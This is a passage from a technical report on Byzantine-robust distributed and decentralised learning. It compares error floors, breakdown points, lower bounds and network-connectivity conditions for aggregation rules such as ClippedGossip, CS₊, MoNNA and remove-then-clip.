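(1/|H|) Σ_{i∈H} ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇f(x)‖² for every x.

When B = 0, the condition reduces to the uniform mean bound with ζ² = G². In the two-agent regression example, the squared average gradient is also x²/4, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1. Some papers, such as *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning* (2023), write B for what this report calls B².

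For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show where the constants come from. Let L_max be the largest smoothness constant among the honest agents' losses, and let f satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with constant μ. Then (G, B)-dissimilarity holds with

- G² equal to twice the mean squared norm of the agents' own gradients at the minimum of f;
- B² = 2L_max/μ − 1.

G² reflects how much the agents disagree at the solution, and B² reflects how unevenly the losses curve. The formula for B² is conservative. In the regression example, L_max = 1 and μ = ½, so the formula gives B² = 3, although B² = 1 is enough.

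More than one pair (G, B) can satisfy the condition. If training stays within |x| ≤ 10, the regression example also satisfies it with G² = 25 and B = 0, but this pair gives a positive error floor, while (0, 1) gives none. For a non-convex f, the condition limits the mean-square difference between the honest agents' gradients to G² at every point where ∇f = 0, including saddles and poor local minima.

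Weaker conditions on the differences between agents exist for other settings. *Near-Optimal Decentralized Stochastic Convex Optimization over Networks* (2026) requires a limit on these differences only at the optimum, for convex losses and no attackers. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) considers a limit on the largest deviation only at the starting model, for training with a server. A condition at a single point always holds for some finite limit.

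### The best possible floor with a server

A server gives the cleanest benchmark, because disagreement between models plays no part. Suppose the server's aggregation rule has robustness coefficient κ. Under (G, B)-dissimilarity and with exact gradients, the error r of the aggregated gradient then satisfies

‖r‖² ≤ κG² + κB²‖∇f(x)‖².

With a step size η = 1/L, the accounting argument from the earlier sections shows that one step lowers the loss by at least

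(η/2) [ (1 − κB²)‖∇f(x)‖² − κG² ].

Adding up T steps gives the theorem of Allouah and colleagues. If κB² < 1,

(1/T) Σ_t ‖∇f(x(t))‖² ≤ κG²/(1 − κB²) + 2LF₀/((1 − κB²)T).

G² adds a fixed error, while B² lets the attackers cancel a fraction κB² of the progress in each step. This cancellation both slows training and raises the error floor, and if κB² reaches 1, the attackers can cancel all progress.

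Ruan and colleagues extend the result to stochastic gradients. With local momentum, they obtain the same floor, κG²/(1 − κB²), plus a part that falls like 1/√T, if κB² is below a constant. Without momentum, the floor also includes the noise term described in the previous section.

No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). Substituting this value for κ gives the best floor that the theorem could ever deliver:

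f G² / (n − (2 + B²)f).

Take n = 20, f = 4 and B = 1. The smallest possible κ is 4/12, or 1/3, and the floor is (1/3)G²/(1 − 1/3) = 0.5 G². The same result comes from 4G²/(20 − 3 · 4). The denominator is positive only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²),

and this fraction is the breakdown point. For B = 1 it is one third, so 20 agents can tolerate 6 attackers but not 7:

| Attackers among 20 agents | Floor for B = 0 | Floor for B = 1 |
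|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 G² | 0.14 G² |
| 4 | 0.33 G² | 0.5 G² |
| 5 | 0.5 G² | 1 G² |
| 6 | 0.75 G² | 3 G² |
| 7 | 1.17 G² | none |

An example with 21 agents in three groups of seven explains the breakdown point. Group 1 reports the loss ½(x − z)², group 2 reports ½x², and group 3 reports a constant loss. Group 3 is honest, and either group 1 or group 2 consists of attackers. If group 1 is honest, the average honest gradient is (x − z)/2 and the mean squared deviation is (x − z)²/4, so G = 0 and B = 1, and the minimum is at z. If group 2 is honest, G and B are the same, but the minimum is at 0. The reports are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can tell which minimum is correct. Since z can be any number, the error has no limit even though G = 0. Allouah and colleagues use nearly flat losses for the third group and cover every B.

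Below the breakdown point, they prove that every algorithm has a squared gradient of at least

¼ · f G²/(n − (2 + B²)f)

on some problem. This is a quarter of the best floor above, so it leaves a factor of four at most. In the case with four attackers, the unavoidable error is between 0.125 G² and 0.5 G², if a rule with the smallest possible κ exists. Allouah and colleagues know of none. The best known rules first replace each vector with the average of its nearest neighbours, which brings κ to the order of f/(n − 2f). They therefore reach the right order of floor, but the theorem guarantees it only for fewer attackers than the breakdown point allows.

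The breakdown point can be very low when the losses curve unevenly. For strongly convex problems, *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) gives a worst-case value of B² = 2(L/μ − 1). When L/μ is 100, B² is 198 and the breakdown point is 0.5%. Real problems may be milder than the worst case. When Allouah and colleagues trained a linear classifier on ten honest agents with one digit each, four rules with nearest-neighbour averaging failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the agents. This threshold is well above 0.5% but well below one half, the breakdown point under a uniform bound.

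### Lower bounds for a given aggregation rule

Most rules have a κ far above the minimum, which raises the floor in the theorem. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collects the known values. With 20% attackers, κ is about 2.7 for the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, 7.1 for the coordinate-wise and geometric medians, and 8 for Krum. The smallest possible value is 0.33. If B = 1, none of these four rules meets the condition κB² < 1.

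Whether such high floors are unavoidable depends on what a lower bound lets the designer choose. The lower bounds of Karimireddy and Allouah hold for every aggregation rule, so even the best rule cannot beat them. Shi and colleagues instead fix κ and look for the worst rule with that coefficient. They show that, for any method that combines past models and aggregated gradients linearly, some problem and some such rule keep the gradient norm at least of order √κ ζ. The square of this bound, κζ², matches the upper bound for B = 0.

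Ruan and colleagues do the same for general B. Their Theorem 4.1 constructs a problem and a rule with coefficient κ on which robust gradient descent, with or without momentum, ends with a squared gradient of at least order κG²/(1 − κB²). The theorem covers only the step sizes and momentum settings in their upper bounds. When κ is much larger than f/(n − 2f), its lower bound is higher than that of Allouah and colleagues. Like Ruan and colleagues' noise bound, however, it concerns an artificial rule rather than, for example, the median.

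Shi and colleagues also ask how many gradients an algorithm must compute to come close to the floor. Let ε be the permitted gap in the gradient norm, not its square. For non-convex losses, each honest agent needs at least the order of

LF₀κσ²/ε⁴ + LF₀σ²/(|H|ε⁴) + LF₀/ε²

stochastic gradients in the worst case. The last term is the cost of finding a stationary point with exact gradients. The middle one is the ordinary cost of noise, which cooperation divides among the honest agents. The first is the extra noise that the aggregation rule lets through, and it does not shrink when agents join. With 10 attackers among 100 agents and the smallest possible κ, 0.125, the first term is about eleven times the middle one. With 100 attackers among 1,000 agents it is about 112 times the middle one.

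Earlier momentum methods reached the optimal floor but needed more gradients than these three terms. Shi et al. use variance reduction and Nesterov's acceleration to match the lower bound for non-convex losses up to logarithmic factors. Their analysis assumes a uniform bound ζ², so the optimal number of gradients under (G, B)-dissimilarity remains open.

### When larger batches shrink B

G and B usually enter a theorem as given constants. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, instead calculate the spread of the gradients for linear regression with a server. Agent i has its own true coefficients and draws τ new samples in each round. The spread then has three sources:

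- differences between the agents' true coefficients, which play the role of G²;
- noise in the outputs, whose effect falls like 1/τ;
- random differences between the agents' inputs, whose effect grows with the distance from the solution and so plays the role of B². It also falls like 1/τ, up to a logarithmic factor.

With enough samples per round, B² becomes small enough for any fixed κ, and the guarantee holds for any share of attackers below one half. The remaining error floor is mainly κ times the mean squared difference between the agents' coefficients.

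This is consistent with the breakdown point of 1/(2 + B²), because Toso et al. assume that the inputs of all honest agents have the identity matrix as their second-moment matrix, which gives all the true losses the same curvature. The remaining curvature differences are sampling errors, which larger batches average out. In the regression example with inputs 1 and 0, the agents' input distributions differ, so no batch size removes the curvature differences. The result therefore applies to agents that measure similar inputs but have different relationships between input and output.

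### Which results survive without a server

The noise lower bounds do not carry over directly to a network, where each agent knows that its own data are honest. The argument about heterogeneity still holds, because the ordinary agents are honest in both problem A and problem B, hold the same data in both, and receive the same messages. They cannot tell whether the unusual agents are honest, so in at least one of the two problems their squared gradient is at least (f/n)ζ²/4. If they train only on their own data, they reach 0, which is the wrong answer in problem B.

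The same reasoning applies to the lower bound of Allouah and colleagues, using the n − 2f agents that are honest in both cases. Both lower bounds therefore hold on a complete network.

The upper bounds transfer less easily. On a complete network with synchronised rounds, agents could imitate a server by using a broadcast protocol that delivers the same n gradients to every honest agent, with each applying the same rule. All honest models would stay identical and the server theorems would apply, but each training step would need several rounds of messages. When agents exchange models directly, the floor that Farhadkhani and colleagues prove for MoNNA with n ≥ 11f matches the lower bound in order, but only under the uniform mean bound.

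The lower bounds still hold on a sparse network, because the argument does not depend on which agents are linked. They apply to any set of f agents that an algorithm must be able to tolerate as attackers. They depend on the number of attackers but not on their position, so one attacker among 100 agents gives the same bound, 0.0025 ζ², at a hub or at the end of a chain. The server upper bounds do not carry over, because no agent sees all the gradients and the agents' models differ.

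(G, B)-dissimilarity is common in decentralised work without attackers. Allouah and colleagues list the analysis of Koloskova and colleagues among those that use it, and *Provably Convergent Decentralized Optimization over Directed Graphs under Generalized Smoothness* (2026) also lets differences between gradients grow with the gradient norm. With attackers, the nearest counterpart is *RESIST* (2025), which studies decentralised training under a condition with two constants, G and D. It covers strongly convex losses and imposes the condition only on a bounded region. For D < 1, the condition bounds the average gradient wherever it holds, so it does not offer the freedom that B provides. No analysis of non-convex training on a sparse network with attackers appears to use (G, B)-dissimilarity.

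The derivation of the floor from α and λ suggests what such a result would look like. With exact gradients and small steps, the attackers' squared bias, averaged over time, is at most Λ times the average of G² + B²‖∇f‖², where

Λ = λ/(1 − √α)².

The accounting argument then gives a floor of ΛG²/(1 − ΛB²), with Λ replacing the server's κ, provided that ΛB² < 1. For the clipping rule CS₊ on a complete network of 100 honest agents and 5 attackers, α = λ = 0.2 and Λ is about 0.65, so B² must be below about 1.5. With a server and the smallest possible κ, the limit on B² would be 19.

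A sparse network tightens the condition further. If γ = 0.1 and the attackers' influence is a tenth of the maximum that Gaucher and colleagues' theorem allows, then α = 0.91, λ = 0.01 and Λ is about 4.7. The limit on B² drops to about 0.2, which excludes even the regression example with two data points. The condition is sufficient for the proof, but nobody has shown that it is necessary.

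## How network connectivity limits the number of attackers

The error floors derived so far apply only if α is below 1, meaning that a round of aggregation removes more disagreement than the attackers can create. On a poorly connected network, a single attacker can prevent this, whichever algorithm the honest agents use. The lower bounds in the previous section depend only on the number of attackers, but whether the honest agents can agree depends on where the attackers are and how much weight their honest neighbours give them.

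### Weight instead of number

One attacker with ten links can do as much damage as ten attackers with one link each, so He and colleagues measure attackers by δ_i, the share of its weight that honest agent i gives them. On a complete network with equal weights, counting attackers works just as well. For example, if 5 of 100 agents are attackers, every honest agent gives them 5% of its weight.

On other networks, counting is also unreliable because an attacker can invent agents. It can claim to be relaying messages from a hundred others, and its neighbours have no way to check.

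An agent can lower the weight of its Byzantine neighbours by giving more weight to its own model. But it does not know which neighbours are Byzantine, so it has to lower the weight of all of them. If every agent halves the weight it gives to its neighbours, δ_max halves, but on a sparse network γ halves too. ClippedGossip's error floor, which is of order δ_max ζ²/γ², then doubles.

The maximum δ_max is a crude measure. If a hundred attackers surround one honest agent, δ_max is close to 1 even if no other honest agent has a Byzantine neighbour. He and colleagues believe that an average of the weights δ_i could replace the maximum, but they do not prove it.

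### One attacker that imitates a clique

Theorem II of He and colleagues shows how much damage one attacker can do. Take a group of k honest agents who are all linked to one another (a clique), and call it A. Each agent in A holds the number 0. One member, the gateway, has two links to the outside, a left one and a right one. Each seems to lead to the gateway of another clique of k agents, and those two gateways are also linked to each other. The agents want to compute the average of all honest numbers. There are two possibilities:

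- The left clique is honest and holds 0. On the right there is only an attacker, which imitates a clique holding 1. The honest average is 0.
- The right clique is honest and holds 1. On the left there is only an attacker, which imitates a clique holding 0. The honest average is 1/2.

Clique A receives the same messages in both cases, so its members reach the same answer in both. That answer is at least 1/4 away from the honest average in one of the cases. Since A contains half of the honest agents, the average error over the network in that case is at least 1/8, however large k is.

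For k = 100, there are 200 honest agents and 9,903 links, and the attacker controls two of them. Classical results on agreement among computers put the limit on attackers at a third of the agents, but here one attacker among 201 agents is already too many. More rounds or a longer memory would not help, because the information that distinguishes the two cases never reaches clique A. A list of all genuine agents with their digital signatures would expose the invented clique. He and colleagues reject the assumption that such a list is available, because agents on a general network cannot know every other agent's identity.

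ClippedGossip provably reduces disagreement when γ > c√δ_max. He et al. write that this condition cannot be improved, citing Theorem II. But in the theorem's example with Metropolis–Hastings weights, the attacker has a weight of 1/(k + 2) at each gateway and the spectral gap γ is at most 2/(k(k + 2)), so the attacker's weight is at least k/2 times γ. The example shows that no algorithm can cope with weights far above γ, but it does not settle what happens between γ² and γ.

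### The general limit

Gaucher and colleagues answer most of that question, using the algebraic connectivity μ₂ of the honest network and the largest Byzantine weight b at any honest agent. They ask for an averaging procedure that always helps. From any starting models and under any attack, it should satisfy

(1/|H|) Σ_{i∈H} ‖x_i⁺ − x̄‖² ≤ r D for some r < 1,

where x̄ is the honest average before the procedure and D the consensus distance.

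Their Theorem 3.5 states that if μ_min ≤ 2b, then for every algorithm there is a network with μ₂ at least μ_min and Byzantine weight at most b on which no r < 1 is possible. A guarantee that relies only on μ₂ and b therefore has to assume

2b < μ₂.

The proof uses three cliques of m agents each. Each agent is also linked to s agents in each of the other two cliques, and all links have weight 1. One clique consists entirely of attackers, but the honest agents do not know which one. Every honest agent has s Byzantine neighbours, so b = s.

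Suppose clique 1 holds x, clique 2 reports x and clique 3 reports y. If clique 3 is Byzantine, all honest agents already agree on x, so D = 0 and the requirement forces clique 1 to stay at x. If clique 2 is Byzantine, clique 1 receives the same messages, so it also stays at x. An agent therefore never changes its value when another clique reports the same value.

Now let cliques 1 and 2 be honest, with values x and y. The attackers in clique 3 report x to clique 1 and y to clique 2. Neither honest clique changes its value, so the distances stay the same and r cannot be below 1.

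To find μ₂ for the two honest cliques, we give every agent in one the value +1 and every agent in the other the value −1. Each agent's value differs by 2 from those of its s neighbours on the other side, so this pattern is an eigenvector of the Laplacian with eigenvalue 2s. Gaucher and colleagues check that no other non-zero eigenvalue is smaller, so μ₂ = 2s = 2b, which is exactly at the limit.

This result does not depend on the clique size m. With m = 100 and s = 1, every honest agent has 100 honest neighbours and one Byzantine neighbour, but no algorithm can guarantee an improvement. A large honest majority around each agent therefore does not protect the network if the honest agents are split into groups with few links between them.

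The argument uses only the fact that agents who already agree must keep their current values. Any aggregation step with finite α and λ has this property, so the same proof rules out (α, λ)-reduction with α < 1 on this network. The derivation of the error floor depends on such a reduction, so it does not apply here.

The argument also depends on attackers being able to send different messages to different neighbours. If clique 3 had to report the same value x to everyone, clique 2 would receive x from both other cliques. Since at least one of them is honest, clique 2 could infer that the honest average is the midpoint of x and y, and move there.

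The limit concerns cooperation. Agents who ignore their neighbours and train alone still reach an error of order ζ², however many attackers there are.

### Two cliques joined by one link

The simplest poorly connected network consists of two honest cliques of k agents with a single link between them. To bound its algebraic connectivity, assign +1 to one clique and −1 to the other again. Only the joining link connects different values, and its squared difference is 4. Dividing by the sum of the squares, 2k, gives

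μ₂ ≤ 2/k.

For k = 10, this bound is 0.2 and μ₂ is about 0.17. One attacker linked to any honest agent makes b = 1, so 2b is about twelve times μ₂. The guarantee for the clipping rule CS₊ requires 4b < μ₂, which fails by an even wider margin. Making the cliques larger lowers μ₂ and widens both gaps.

CS₊ fails on this network. Suppose each agent prepares for one Byzantine neighbour by setting b = 1, which makes the clipping threshold the second-largest distance to a neighbour. Let all agents in one clique hold 0 and all agents in the other hold 1. Each agent on the link between the cliques has one neighbour at distance 1 and all others at distance 0. Its threshold is therefore 0, so it ignores the only message from the other clique. The cliques never agree, even without an attacker. Trimming has the same effect because it drops the one message that differs. Setting b = 0 would restore communication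 but leave the agents unprotected.

Adding links between the cliques solves the problem. If each agent has s neighbours in the other clique, μ₂ is 2s, and CS₊ with b = 1 needs 2s > 4, so each agent needs three such links, or 30 in total between two cliques of ten. He et al. recommend adding random links. In their network of the same size, a second link raised γ from 0.0154 to 0.0286, which nearly doubles the speed of agreement without attackers. With Metropolis–Hastings weights, however, an attacker next to an ordinary member of a clique has a weight of 1/11, so the CS₊ guarantee would need a γ of about 0.36.

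Theorem 3.5 shows that when 2b ≥ μ₂, each algorithm fails on some network with those values of b and μ₂. It does not imply that algorithms fail on every such network, and Gaucher and colleagues note that other properties of a network might yield better guarantees for particular cases. In the two cliques of ten, for example, the only attacker could be linked to a single agent that is not at either end of the joining link. That agent would use CS₊ with b = 1, and all the others would know that their neighbours are honest and use plain averaging.

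The proof of Theorem 3.3 multiplies the squared errors that attackers cause by 1/μ₂, which is about 5.9 on this network. This factor applies when errors at many agents together push the two cliques apart. For an error at a single agent, the factor is only about 0.4. Redoing the proof with 0.4 instead of 5.9 shows that the attacker can undo at most about 80% of the progress in a step, so the honest models still move closer to their original average.

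The example depends on the agents knowing where an attacker could be. If any agent might have a Byzantine neighbour, every agent has to protect itself, and the cliques lose contact as described above. A guarantee in terms of μ₂ and b doesn't require this knowledge, but it must hold for the worst placement of the attackers.

### How many attackers each method tolerates

The sufficient conditions in the literature differ by orders of magnitude:

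- For training with ClippedGossip, the proof of He and colleagues needs δ_max ≤ γ²/10,240.
- Wu and colleagues need a contraction constant c_W below p/(8√|H|). Gaucher and colleagues translate this into 8b√|H| ≤ μ₂.
- CS₊ needs 4b < μ₂. Trimming, and ClippedGossip with its theoretical radius, need 8b < μ₂ according to the analysis of Gaucher and colleagues.
- MoNNA, the method of Farhadkhani and colleagues, works only on complete networks. It needs n ≥ 11f with one round of averaging per gradient step, or n > 5f with a number of rounds that grows like log n.

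The two conditions can be compared on a complete network. With h honest agents, f attackers and links of weight 1, μ₂ = h and b = f. The condition for CS₊ becomes 4f < h, so attackers must make up less than one fifth of all agents. The limit 2b < μ₂ becomes 2f < h, so attackers must make up less than one third, which agrees with the classical results.

| Method | Condition | Tolerated share | Attackers among 1,000 agents |
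|---|---|---|---|
| ClippedGossip, analysis of He and colleagues | 10,240 f ≤ n | 0.01% | 0 |
| Condition of Wu and colleagues, as translated | 8f ≤ √h | shrinks as the network grows | 3 |
| MoNNA, one round | 11f ≤ n | 1/11 | 90 |
| ClippedGossip, analysis of Gaucher and colleagues | 8f < h | 1/9 | 111 |
| MoNNA, several rounds | 5f < n | 1/5 | 199 |
| CS₊ | 4f < h | 1/5 | 199 |
| Limit for any algorithm | 2f < h | 1/3 | 333 |

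The two rows for ClippedGossip differ only in the proof. The figure of 3 is generous because it comes from setting c_W equal to the attackers' share of the weight, and the bound on c_W that Wu and colleagues prove for IOS is much larger than that share.

The table puts MoNNA at a disadvantage because its guarantee allows messages to arrive late. If CS₊ also has to proceed without the missing messages, its condition tightens to 8b < μ₂ and it tolerates 111 attackers, compared with 90 for MoNNA with one round.

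The conditions differ by a larger factor on sparse networks, because the one for training with ClippedGossip depends on γ² and the one for CS₊ depends on γ. With Metropolis–Hastings weights, μ₂ is at least γ, so δ_max < γ/4 is enough for CS₊. For γ = 0.35, this allows attackers a weight of almost 9%, while the ClippedGossip condition allows about 0.001%. For γ = 0.1, the limits are 2.5% and 0.0001%. The problem itself therefore does not require the square in He and colleagues' condition, contrary to their reading of Theorem II.

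Tolerated attackers can still do harm, because the conditions ensure only that the error floor is finite. In Farhadkhani and colleagues' proposition for plain SGD, the floor is proportional to λ/(1 − α)². For CS₊ on a complete network of 1,000 agents, this factor is about 1.4 with 100 attackers and about 25,000 with 199.

The gap between one fifth and one third comes from the factor ρ = 2 in the guarantee for CS₊. A practical rule with ρ = 1 would close it, but Gaucher and colleagues leave open whether one exists.

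### The older conditions for trimmed means

Earlier work on sparse networks mostly used trimmed means, where an agent discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values it receives in each coordinate and averages the rest. The conditions for these methods are based on the numbers of neighbours and links rather than on eigenvalues.

According to He and colleagues, one line of this work assumes that each honest agent has at least 2f + 1 neighbours, where f is the number of attackers in the whole network. It also assumes that the honest agents stay connected if any f links are removed. Two cliques joined by a single link violate this second condition if there is even one attacker, however far it is from that link. He and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic and criticise the results for proving convergence only in the limit, without a rate.

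Their guarantee can hold even for honest agents whose neighbours are mostly Byzantine, so they present it as more widely applicable. This is correct only in a narrow sense, because the condition δ_max ≤ γ²/10,240 requires such an agent to give its Byzantine neighbours at most 0.01% of its weight in total, without knowing which neighbours are Byzantine.

In 2013, LeBlanc and colleagues introduced a more refined condition called r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two disjoint groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside its group. If no honest agent has more than F Byzantine neighbours and the network is (2F + 1)-robust, agents that discard the F most extreme values on each side come to agree. The two cliques with a single link are only 1-robust, because no agent has more than one neighbour in the other clique.

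Gaucher and colleagues suggest comparing r-robust networks with algebraic connectivity, μ₂. One direction of the comparison follows from counting links. If all links have weight 1, any group of at most half of the honest agents has at least μ₂/2 outgoing links per member, so some member has at least μ₂/2 neighbours outside the group. Of any two disjoint groups, at least one is this small, so the honest network is (2b + 1)-robust when 4b < μ₂. The older condition therefore holds wherever the guarantee for CS₊ does.

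The reverse is false, because a network can be 3-robust and still have a very small μ₂. One example starts with five agents, all linked to one another, and adds agents one at a time, each linked to the three added just before it. Adding an agent with three links to a 3-robust network leaves it 3-robust, so the resulting strip is 3-robust at any length. Trimmed means can handle one Byzantine neighbour per honest agent on this network. With 1,000 agents, however, μ₂ is only about 0.00014, whereas CS₊ would need it to be more than 4.

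The older condition allows such networks because trimmed means give a weaker guarantee. The agents agree on a value within the range of the honest values, but it need not be close to the average. In training, the agents therefore minimise some weighted combination of their losses, with weights that nobody sets in advance. Wu and colleagues cite a result of this kind for a trimmed-mean method with exact gradients.

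A stricter version of the agreement problem requires the agents' common vector to be a weighted average of the honest vectors, so that it lies in their convex hull. Gaucher and colleagues cite a proof that iterative methods cannot achieve this with fewer than (d + 2)f + 1 agents, where d is the number of parameters. For a model with 100,000 parameters, tolerating a single attacker (f = 1) would take at least 100,003 agents. Their own requirement, r < 1, concerns only the mean squared distance from the average, so the limit it places on the number of attackers does not depend on d.

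BRIDGE, which Fang, Yang and Bajwa published in 2022, uses trimmed means and similar rules for decentralised gradient descent. Farhadkhani and colleagues list it as tolerating any share of attackers below one half. This can exceed one third because the one-third limit applies only when agents must average their different vectors. BRIDGE does not need that average, since it assumes that all agents draw their data from the same distribution, so each could find the right model alone. The results for BRIDGE also assume exact gradients and losses that are strongly convex near the solution, and they include no rate of convergence.

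## The known bounds compared, and how tight they are

When a network meets a theorem's condition, the error floor is finite, and its size is what matters. The published floors differ in notation, data assumptions and which model they describe. Much of the disagreement between them disappears when they are put in common terms, and part of the rest comes from the proofs rather than the algorithms.

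### Remove-then-clip

One of the rules to compare is a repair of ClippedGossip, whose theoretical clipping radius requires an agent to know which neighbours are honest. Yang and Ghaderi (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation*, replace this knowledge with a filter. An agent first drops its farthest neighbours one by one, as long as their total weight stays within δ_max. It then clips the differences to the neighbours it has kept, using the radius

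τ = √( (1/δ_max) Σ_{j kept} w_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖² ),

and gives the weight of the dropped neighbours to its own model. The published formula also takes an expectation over the squared distances. The agent has to know δ_max, and Yang and Ghaderi suggest starting with a low guess and raising it until training works.

The filter ensures that no surviving attacker lies farther away than the agent's farthest honest neighbour. If an attacker survives, the agent reached its limit on dropped weight before removing all the attackers, so some of the weight it dropped must have belonged to an honest neighbour at least as far away. Attackers therefore cannot inflate the radius by sending extreme values.

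Yang and Ghaderi prove a lemma that bounds the squared error of one aggregation by 10δ_max times the squared distance to the farthest honest neighbour. They also state a theorem that, with momentum, gives an error floor of order δ_max ζ²/γ², the same as for ClippedGossip. The conference paper does not prove the theorem, and it is not obvious how it follows from the lemma. Like the contraction constant of Wu and colleagues, the lemma uses the farthest distance, which the consensus distance bounds only loosely.

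### The floors in one notation

Gaucher and colleagues state the floor for their clipping rule CS₊ in Corollary 4.8, in terms of γ and the ratio θ = 2ρb/μ₂. They write δ for θ, and the corollary omits b by mistake. If agents average once per gradient step, the floor is of order ζ²/(γ²(1 − θ)²). If they average 1/(γ(1 − θ)) times per step, up to a logarithmic factor, the main text gives a floor of order θζ²/(γ(1 − θ)), but the appendix has (1 − θ)² in the denominator instead of 1 − θ. The appendix is right, because the result follows from a bound on the drift of the average, and that bound contains the square.

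To compare this with the other floors, set the averaging step size to 1/μ_max. The attackers' weight in the average is then δ_max = b/μ_max, and

θ = 2ρ δ_max/γ, so θ/γ = 2ρ δ_max/γ².

For CS₊, with ρ = 2, the many-round floor is therefore 4δ_max ζ²/γ² when θ is small, which agrees in order with ClippedGossip.

In the table, Z² bounds the largest squared deviation of any honest agent's gradient, and ζ² bounds the mean squared deviation. Z² can be almost |H| times as large as ζ². As before, p is the squared version of the spectral gap, and Δ is the factor that grows without limit as c_W approaches its maximum.

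| Method | Order of the floor | Condition | Is σ² in the floor? | Holds for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClippedGossip, He and colleagues | δ_max ζ²/γ² | δ_max ≤ γ²/10,240 | no | average model |
| Remove-then-clip, Yang and Ghaderi | δ_max Z²/γ² | δ_max at most a constant times γ² | no | average model |
| IOS, Wu and colleagues | c_W² \|H\| (1 + Δ)(σ² + Z²) | c_W < p/(8√\|H\|) | yes | average model |
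| MoNNA, one round, Farhadkhani and colleagues | (f/n) ζ² | complete network, n ≥ 11f | no | every honest agent |
| MoNNA, about log n rounds | (f²/n) ζ² | complete network, n > 5f | no | every honest agent |
| CS₊, one round, Gaucher and colleagues | (1 − γ(1 − θ)) ζ²/(γ²(1 − θ)²) | θ < 1 | no | every honest agent |
| CS₊, many rounds | θζ²/(γ(1 − θ)²) | θ < 1 | no | every honest agent |

The last column matters less than it seems, because He et al. and Wu et al. also prove that the consensus distance goes to zero in long runs. By smoothness, their floors then carry over to individual agents, and only the part of the bound that vanishes with time gets worse.

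The condition column is more misleading, because a bound can be finite without being useful. For γ = 0.35, the condition for CS₊ allows a Byzantine weight of almost 9%. But in the simplest case, with exact gradients and many rounds, the bound is below ζ², the level an agent reaches by training alone, only for Byzantine weights up to about 0.8%.

### Without attackers

If there are no attackers and the agents know it, δ_max, c_W and θ are all zero, and every floor vanishes except that of CS₊ with one round. That floor becomes (1 − γ)ζ²/γ², which is 90ζ² for γ = 0.1. It cannot be a real error, because CS₊ with b = 0 never clips and is then decentralised SGD with momentum, which has no floor.

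The spurious term comes from the theorem for MoNNA, into which Gaucher and colleagues insert their own α and λ. In that theorem, the constant in front of ζ² is

36c₁ + 27λ(4c₁ + 9), with c₁ = 18α(1 + α)/(1 − α)².

The term 36c₁ depends only on α, so it remains when λ is zero.

It arises from the momentum error in the potential function of Farhadkhani and colleagues, which is the difference between the average momentum and the average of the honest gradients at the agents' own models. That average gradient changes as the models move, and the proof bounds the change using the models' distances from their average before and after the round. This bound in effect allows the whole pattern of disagreement to change every round, so the average gradient can jump by an amount of order ηLζ/(1 − α). The momentum averages gradients over roughly 1/(6ηL) rounds, so it may lag by that many jumps. The product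 of the two does not depend on η, so smaller steps do not reduce the resulting error.

In a real run, the pattern of disagreement settles down and the target barely moves. He and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the momentum with gradients at the average model. Disagreement then adds at most about 2L² times the consensus distance, which vanishes as the steps shrink. With the same comparison in the MoNNA proof, every lasting ζ² term would carry the factor λ. The one-round floor for CS₊ would be of order λζ²/(1 − α)², or

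θζ²/(γ(1 − θ)²),

exactly the order that Corollary 4.8 gives for many rounds. The proposition of Farhadkhani and colleagues for plain SGD already has this factor, though it multiplies σ² + ζ². The apparent advantage of extra averaging rounds for the floor is thus a product of the proof.

The error floor remains when agents guard against attackers but none are present. Suppose five honest agents on a complete network have losses ½(x − z_i)² with targets z_i of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11. They use exact gradients, CS₊ with b = 1 and four averaging rounds per gradient step. The average loss has its minimum at 5, but the agents settle at about 4.13 because four of them clip the message from the agent with target 11. The squared gradient of the average loss there is about 0.75, compared with ζ² = 10. Protection against attackers makes some error of this kind unavoidable, since the agent with target 11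 could have been an attacker.

### On a complete network

On a complete network, where γ = 1, every floor should be compared with the lower bound of order (f/n)ζ² that holds for all algorithms. ClippedGossip and one-round MoNNA match this bound up to constant factors. CS₊ also matches it, with one or many rounds, as long as θ = 4f/|H| is bounded away from 1, because its floor is θζ²/(1 − θ)² in both cases.

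MoNNA with several averaging rounds has an error floor of (f²/n)ζ², which is f times the lower bound of (f/n)ζ². The gap arises because attackers can move the average a little in each round, and the proof assumes the largest possible movement. If 10% of the agents are attackers, f²/n is n/100, so the floor rises as the network grows and exceeds ζ² above 100 agents.

The floor for IOS also looks too high. On a complete network, c_W is at most about 12f/n, so for few attackers

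c_W² |H| ≈ 144 f · (f/n),

which is larger than f/n by the number of attackers and a constant. But this floor multiplies Z², not ζ², and a lower bound under the stricter assumption is different. If no honest gradient may deviate from the average by more than Z, the attackers in the argument of Allouah and colleagues have to choose a smaller target z, and the unavoidable squared gradient is only

¼ (f/(n − 2f))² Z².

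With 5 attackers among 100 agents, this is about 0.0008 Z². The published error floor for IOS is larger than the correct order under its own assumption, by a factor that grows with the size of the network.

The rule itself does better on a complete network with exact gradients and small steps, where we can track the farthest honest model's distance directly rather than through the consensus distance. The gradient step adds at most ηZ to this distance. If c_W is small enough, aggregation shrinks the distance, and the attackers move the average by only about c_W ηZ per round. The error floor is then of order c_W² Z², or (f/n)² Z², which matches the lower bound. This argument works for up to about 3% attackers on a network of any size, far more than the published condition allows.

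Remove-then-clip has a similar gap between its bound and its behaviour. Yang and Ghaderi compare their floor with a lower bound of order δ_max ζ², but that lower bound uses the mean limit, while they assume the limit Z² on every agent. Their lemma can also be sharpened if the radius uses the actual distances. Let M be the distance to the farthest honest neighbour. The kept attackers and the dropped honest neighbours each add an error of at most δ_max M. Clipping adds at most the same amount, because the radius is chosen so that the clipped messages have a total weight of at most δ_max. The squared error is therefore at most 9δ_max² M² instead of 10δ_max M². The new bound is about 22 times smaller for δ_max = 5%, and on a complete network it gives a floor of the right order, (f/n)² Z².

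### With identical data

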